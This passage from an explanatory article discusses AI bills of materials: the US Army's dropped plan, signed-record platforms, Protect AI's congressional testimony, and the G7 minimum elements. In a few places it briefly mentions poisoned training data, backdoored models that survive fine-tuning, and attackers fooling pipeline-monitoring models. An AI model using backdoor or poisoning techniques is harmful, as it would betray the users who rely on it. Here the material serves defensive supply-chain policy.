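The suppliers objected for a different reason, fearing that such detailed lists would expose their trade secrets. In April 2024 the Army dropped the plan, as the military news site Breaking Defense reported. Young Bang, the Army official behind it, proposed a "summary card" instead, which he compared to a baseball card, with a few facts about the algorithm and its intended use. *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler baseball cards* (Demarest, 2024) quotes a project leader, Bharat Patel, on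 what the Army wanted to know, including "who touched that model" and whether anyone could have poisoned it. Bang's proposed card would not include that information. By September the Army was planning a separate bill of materials for data but still had no formal AIBOM policy, according to Federal News Network's *Army set to require SBOMs for new software by early next year* (2024).

As a compromise, Ngo suggests that suppliers redact or encrypt the confidential parts of a list and provide signed statements about them. That could satisfy a customer who only wants assurance that a check took place. It would be less useful to the bank after the DataCo fraud, because the bank could not search for a dataset whose name the supplier had hidden. Ngo expects that a list for a closed model may contain little more than the vendor's name, the version and a file hash.

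### False entries

A complete list may still be wrong. Publishers supply much of the information on Hugging Face, including the licence labels that *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) studied. MITRE advises developers to digitally sign the parts of an AIBOM that record where models and data came from. A signature shows who issued this information and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the issuer told the truth.

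Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, try to remove the need to trust the issuer. Developers submit their data and settings to a platform, which trains the model. The platform hashes every input and output file, then writes and signs the AIBOM itself. In tests, writing the AIBOM took under half a second, in jobs that lasted 13 seconds to nearly four minutes. Anyone with the platform's public key can later check that the files match the AIBOM.

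The platform's main drawback is that it limits what developers can do. They cannot run their own code on it, because the code might interfere with the record, and the prototype supports only a few kinds of training. Few AI companies would accept these limits today. The platform also would not have caught the DataCo fraud. Vandendriessche and colleagues say that "malicious but valid datasets" escape detection, because the system doesn't check the data's quality or the intent behind it. In the bank's case, it would have produced an authentic, accurate record of training on poisoned data.

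### Whether anyone uses the lists

Moyle's more basic objection is that AIBOMs may be years from general use, since SBOMs have caught on slowly despite years of pressure from governments and large customers. He still thinks AIBOMs are worth asking for, because the request makes a security team find out what AI its colleagues are building and where the parts come from. That knowledge reduces risk even if no formal list ever arrives. This is a good argument for asking questions, but a weaker one for buying a product that generates AIBOMs.

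The situation had apparently not changed much by August 2026. According to the description of *What's in your AI?* (Friedman, 2026), a conference session by SBOM pioneer Allan Friedman, most organisations adopting AI are still "flying blind".

Organisations also have to act on the list once they have it. *Software Transparency Is Changing* (Schleifer, 2026) introduces an interview with Friedman about what they should do with SBOM data. The question is more pressing because in 2026 AI tools have been finding software flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. A company that has to check its systems against many new flaws will get far more use out of an inventory than one that checks a few times a year. But if nobody has yet written a fixed version of tokenlib, the bank's search will only identify the exposed system. The bank must then decide whether to isolate payment-flagger, switch it off,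 or keep it running and watch it closely.

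## Whether government should standardise or require it

Protect AI took the idea to Congress on 12 December 2023, when its chief executive, Ian Swanson, testified before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. Swanson spoke for the company he and Dehghanpisheh had founded. Dehghanpisheh did not testify, and the requests are in Swanson's words.

### What Protect AI asked for

In *Considering DHS’ and CISA’s Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence*, a written statement for the hearing, Swanson (2023) recommended an AIBOM standard that NIST, the US standards agency, would help write. He argued that ordinary SBOMs do not adequately cover the data, algorithms and training processes that set AI apart. He also asked Congress to expand a Senate bill on paying outside researchers to find flaws in military AI, and to listen to start-ups as well as large companies. These proposals all suited Protect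 AI, a start-up that sold AIBOM software and ran its own bounty programme.

The statement helps explain the slogan Dehghanpisheh also used. Swanson said that makers and users of AI "should be required to see, know, and manage their AI risk". By "see", he meant having tools for looking inside AI systems. By "know", he meant finding out where the threats are by making an AIBOM and scanning what is on it. By "manage", he meant having policies for responding when something goes wrong.

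In person, Swanson asked the members whether they would eat a slice of cake if nobody knew its baker, ingredients or recipe. Andrew Garbarino, the subcommittee's chairman, said he probably would have. Swanson also asked whether any witness, business or agency could produce a complete inventory of the AI models it used, including their ingredients and the people involved. He thought none could, and nobody on the panel offered an inventory (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

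The question was good, but it concerned a different inventory from the AIBOM Dehghanpisheh wanted to standardise. An agency could have a perfect AIBOM for every system it knew about and still miss others. Debbie Taylor Moore of IBM Consulting came closer to the inventory the question implied when she said CISA needed to know which applications contained AI and suggested improving an existing "AI usage inventory" with common definitions.

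Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had suggested both kinds of list in earlier testimony to Congress. He wanted agencies to list their AI systems in order of priority, along with the resources used to build them, and thought this might be easier if they had incentives to collect SBOMs. Lohn was not selling an AIBOM product, and he asked for neither a new standard nor a mandate. He warned that there was no good way to tell whether a downloaded model had a backdoor, and that a backdoor could survive when a developer adapted the model to a new task. So rather than rely on lists to catch sabotage, he also recommended trusted copies of common AI resources and more AI expertise on the government's security-testing teams.

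Swanson divided the work in a similar way when a member asked about attacks on power grids and pipelines. He described an attacker who tricks the models monitoring a pipeline's pumps and valves into dismissing pressure warnings. He proposed having experts attack the models first to find the weakness. The inventory would record which infrastructure contained machine learning, so that the testers would know where to look.

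Swanson told Morgan Luttrell, a congressman from Texas, that the simplest first step was to "use and require" an AIBOM, which went beyond asking for a standard. Luttrell doubted that anyone could hold so much information, and asked how the government would share it with "Rosie's Flower Shop in Magnolia, Texas". Swanson replied that software from his company and others could already index models and make the lists, but admitted that reaching small businesses was a challenge. A flower shop would rarely need to write an AIBOM, because it gets its AI inside other companies' products. It mostly needs those companies to keep lists and warn it when something is wrong.

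On the day of the hearing, Protect AI published a post in which Swanson urged the government, its contractors and regulated industries to adopt AIBOMs. The post also promoted the company's Radar product.

### Whether AI needs its own standard

Garbarino had taken the opposite view in opening the hearing, saying that AI was software "at its core" and that CISA should add it to existing programmes instead of creating new ones. Eric Swalwell, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was pleased that CISA's plan for AI already did this, including in its work on SBOMs.

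Martin Stanley, CISA's strategic technology branch chief, told Dehghanpisheh much the same after joining him as guest host on The MLSecOps Podcast's *Securing AI*. Stanley said that, in terms of systems and data, "CISA considers AI to be software". The agency's existing campaign to get manufacturers to build security into their products therefore covered AI too. He said the harm AI systems may do to people had to be looked at differently.

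Dehghanpisheh did not dispute this, but later in the episode he pointed out that scanning a model is different from scanning source code. Companies also have to see how the parts of an AI system connect and who is using and sharing them. He said they need new tools for this scanning, visibility, auditing and tracing, which he imagined would "complement your existing processes", but he never mentioned a bill of materials.

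One of the guests, Gary Givental of IBM, had tried the "AI is software" approach. His team ran security services for other companies and began by protecting its AI like any other internal technology. But it trained its models on data from customers' systems, so it also had to consider whether that data was safe. Givental said that with ordinary software, the team had mostly worried about its own bugs, outside libraries and licences.

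In an August 2023 article, four months before Swanson's testimony, CISA argued that, because AI is software, SBOMs should include AI models and their dependencies, "including data". *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo by Friedman and Leiserson (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, quotes the article. The two sides therefore largely agreed about what to record and differed over whether to extend the existing standard or write another.

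The choice still matters in practice. With a separate standard, a supplier might have to list the same code libraries twice. Extending the SBOM avoids this and lets people keep using their existing tools, but it makes the AI-specific part easy to leave out. CISA has done roughly that. It applies its July 2026 SBOM standard to AI software and says that such software may need additional elements, but it puts those elements outside the standard's scope, so Swanson's complaint about ordinary SBOMs is still fair.

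Swanson was less clear about what a new standard would add. CycloneDX had introduced a format for recording models six months before he testified. But the format could not settle which of its many fields a supplier should fill in, and there was no agreement on that.

Protect AI had a second chance to make this case in March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its plan for AI. The company's reply, *Securing U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2025), does not mention a bill of materials. Protect AI instead recommends more visibility into the AI supply chain, model scanning as a routine part of software security, and digital signatures that would show who made a model and reveal tampering. The company does not explain the change. One possible reason is that scanning and signatures do more than a list to stop a bad model before anyone uses it. They were also close to what Protect AI was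 selling by then. Dehghanpisheh is not one of the reply's two named contacts.

### What the G7 agencies agreed

The most detailed official answer came from the cybersecurity agencies of the G7. Their concept paper, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2025), set out what an AI bill of materials should achieve and what work remained. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed it with 50 "minimum elements" in seven groups. Italy and Germany led the work, and CISA took part for the United States.

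| Group | Elements | What they record | Closest part of Dehghanpisheh's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when and with what tool | Continuous updates, in part |
| System | 9 | Components, producer, how data moves and how the system uses it | Dependencies and pipelines |
| Models | 13 | Version, file hash, earlier model, training methods, licence | Models and licences |
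| Datasets | 10 | Origin, collection, labelling, file hash, sensitivity, licence | Origin of training data, and licences |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system, and a link to a hardware list | Pipelines |
| Security | 4 | Protections, certifications, links to known vulnerabilities | Known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | Measures of security and reliability | None |

The agencies included nearly everything Dehghanpisheh wanted, except "unknown" vulnerabilities. They also added file hashes, which the bank in the earlier example could have used to detect the stranger's copy of its base model. If the seller filled in the dataset group, the bank would learn who had contributed to its training data and how they labelled it.

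The agencies' list matches Dehghanpisheh's proposal less closely on pipelines. A supplier may describe how it trained a model by linking to a document, which a person can read but a search tool may not be able to use. Dehghanpisheh also wanted continuous updates. The list has fields for dates and version numbers, but the agencies set no timetable for updating it.

The similarity does not show that he influenced them. The G7 document cites neither Dehghanpisheh nor Protect AI, and both CycloneDX and CISA had taken up the idea before Swanson went to Congress.

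The G7 agencies mostly sided with CISA on whether AI needs a separate standard. They say that AI systems are software, that ordinary SBOMs still apply, and that the new elements supplement them. They also say the list is not enough by itself, and that its users must connect it to resources such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. The group considered recording how autonomous a system is, which would help show how much damage it could do if hijacked. It left this out because countries may want to deal with autonomy differently, perhaps through safety rules.

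The working group calls the elements "not mandatory" and says they create no requirements, standards or legislation. They may still have some indirect force. According to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the guidance could help companies meet certain EU AI Act obligations, which will be binding once they take effect. Friedman and Leiserson add that the Act requires documentation on a system's software, training data and testing, though not an AIBOM as such.

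### Whether to require AIBOMs now

The US government has become less insistent even about ordinary SBOMs. The federal effort began with a 2021 executive order, issued after the SolarWinds attack. In 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, told them to use only software whose makers declared that they followed secure development practices, and allowed agencies to ask for an SBOM as well. OMB withdrew that policy in January 2026 with memo M-26-05, which lets each agency decide what assurance it needs. Agencies may still require an SBOM in a contract, but the memo does not oblige them to.

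European law is stricter. CISA notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to provide an SBOM as part of their technical documentation. But an SBOM lists software, so a supplier could probably comply without naming a training dataset.

Friedman and Leiserson believe organisations will need AIBOMs to manage AI supply-chain risks, and they want government to encourage them. But they warn against requiring AIBOMs before people agree on what one is. Under a vague rule, some suppliers would do too little. Others would spend money collecting information that reduces no risk, raising costs and slowing the adoption of AI. Customers would also receive lists that differed too much to combine or search together.

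Friedman and Leiserson do not think the G7 elements solve this problem. They argue that a voluntary list cannot set a minimum standard, and that the G7 agencies wrote it without enough input from the people who would use it. The first argument is not entirely convincing, because CISA's SBOM standard creates no new requirements either, and they hold up its 2021 predecessor as a model. Their better objection is that some elements are too open-ended. Under "security controls", for example, one supplier might mention encryption and another might describe its physical security, staff procedures and defences against prompt injection. Both would have filled in the field, but a customer could not compare their answers.

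They would start with a smaller set of facts about models and datasets, attached to a full SBOM, and add more later. Friedman has spent years promoting SBOMs, which makes his caution about mandating AIBOMs more persuasive.

The history of SBOMs partly supports both sides. Friedman and Leiserson credit their progress to an open process in which software companies, security researchers and open-source developers agreed on the basics. But government pressure also played a part, as a deadline from a large customer can push people to settle what they might otherwise discuss for years. The first official list of minimum elements appeared in 2021 in response to that year's executive order, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025).

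Other witnesses at the 2023 hearing had doubts about regulation in general. Timothy O'Neill of Hitachi Vantara, a technology company that works with manufacturers, warned that overlapping requirements from several agencies could discourage smaller firms from adopting AI. He still supported keeping the records. In written answers after the hearing, he said that SBOMs for industrial AI need more updates because the AI stays in use for so long. He also wanted companies to track where their training and test data came from and who had changed it.

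Alex Stamos of the security company SentinelOne thought Congress should regulate what AI does to people, not the models companies build it from. If an insurer discriminates against a customer, he said, the law should punish the discrimination, whether or not there is "some model buried in it". Stamos was not discussing AIBOMs, which disclose what is in a system without restricting it. His approach might create demand for them, because an insurer responsible for its software's decisions would have good reason to ask who trained the model and on what data. He also wanted Congress to clarify when companies further up the supply chain share the liability, which would be hard to establish without some record of who supplied what.

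The government can also create demand as a customer, without a law that covers everybody. Greenberg Traurig reports that companies that want to work on Golden Dome, the planned US missile-defence system, will have to prepare bills of materials that document components throughout the supply chain. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to be making AIBOMs internally already, possibly in anticipation of government requirements.

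Government buying power may also help where voluntary disclosure has failed. Few model publishers name their training data, and an ordinary customer has little leverage because the supplier can sell to someone else. A government department is harder to refuse, though the US Army still dropped its plan for AIBOMs after suppliers objected that the lists would expose their trade secrets. The Army was acting alone and asking for a great deal of detail. Suppliers might find it harder to refuse if many agencies requested the same short list, such as the model's version and file hash, the model it was based on, and the names of the main datasets. They would probably still object to naming the datasets.
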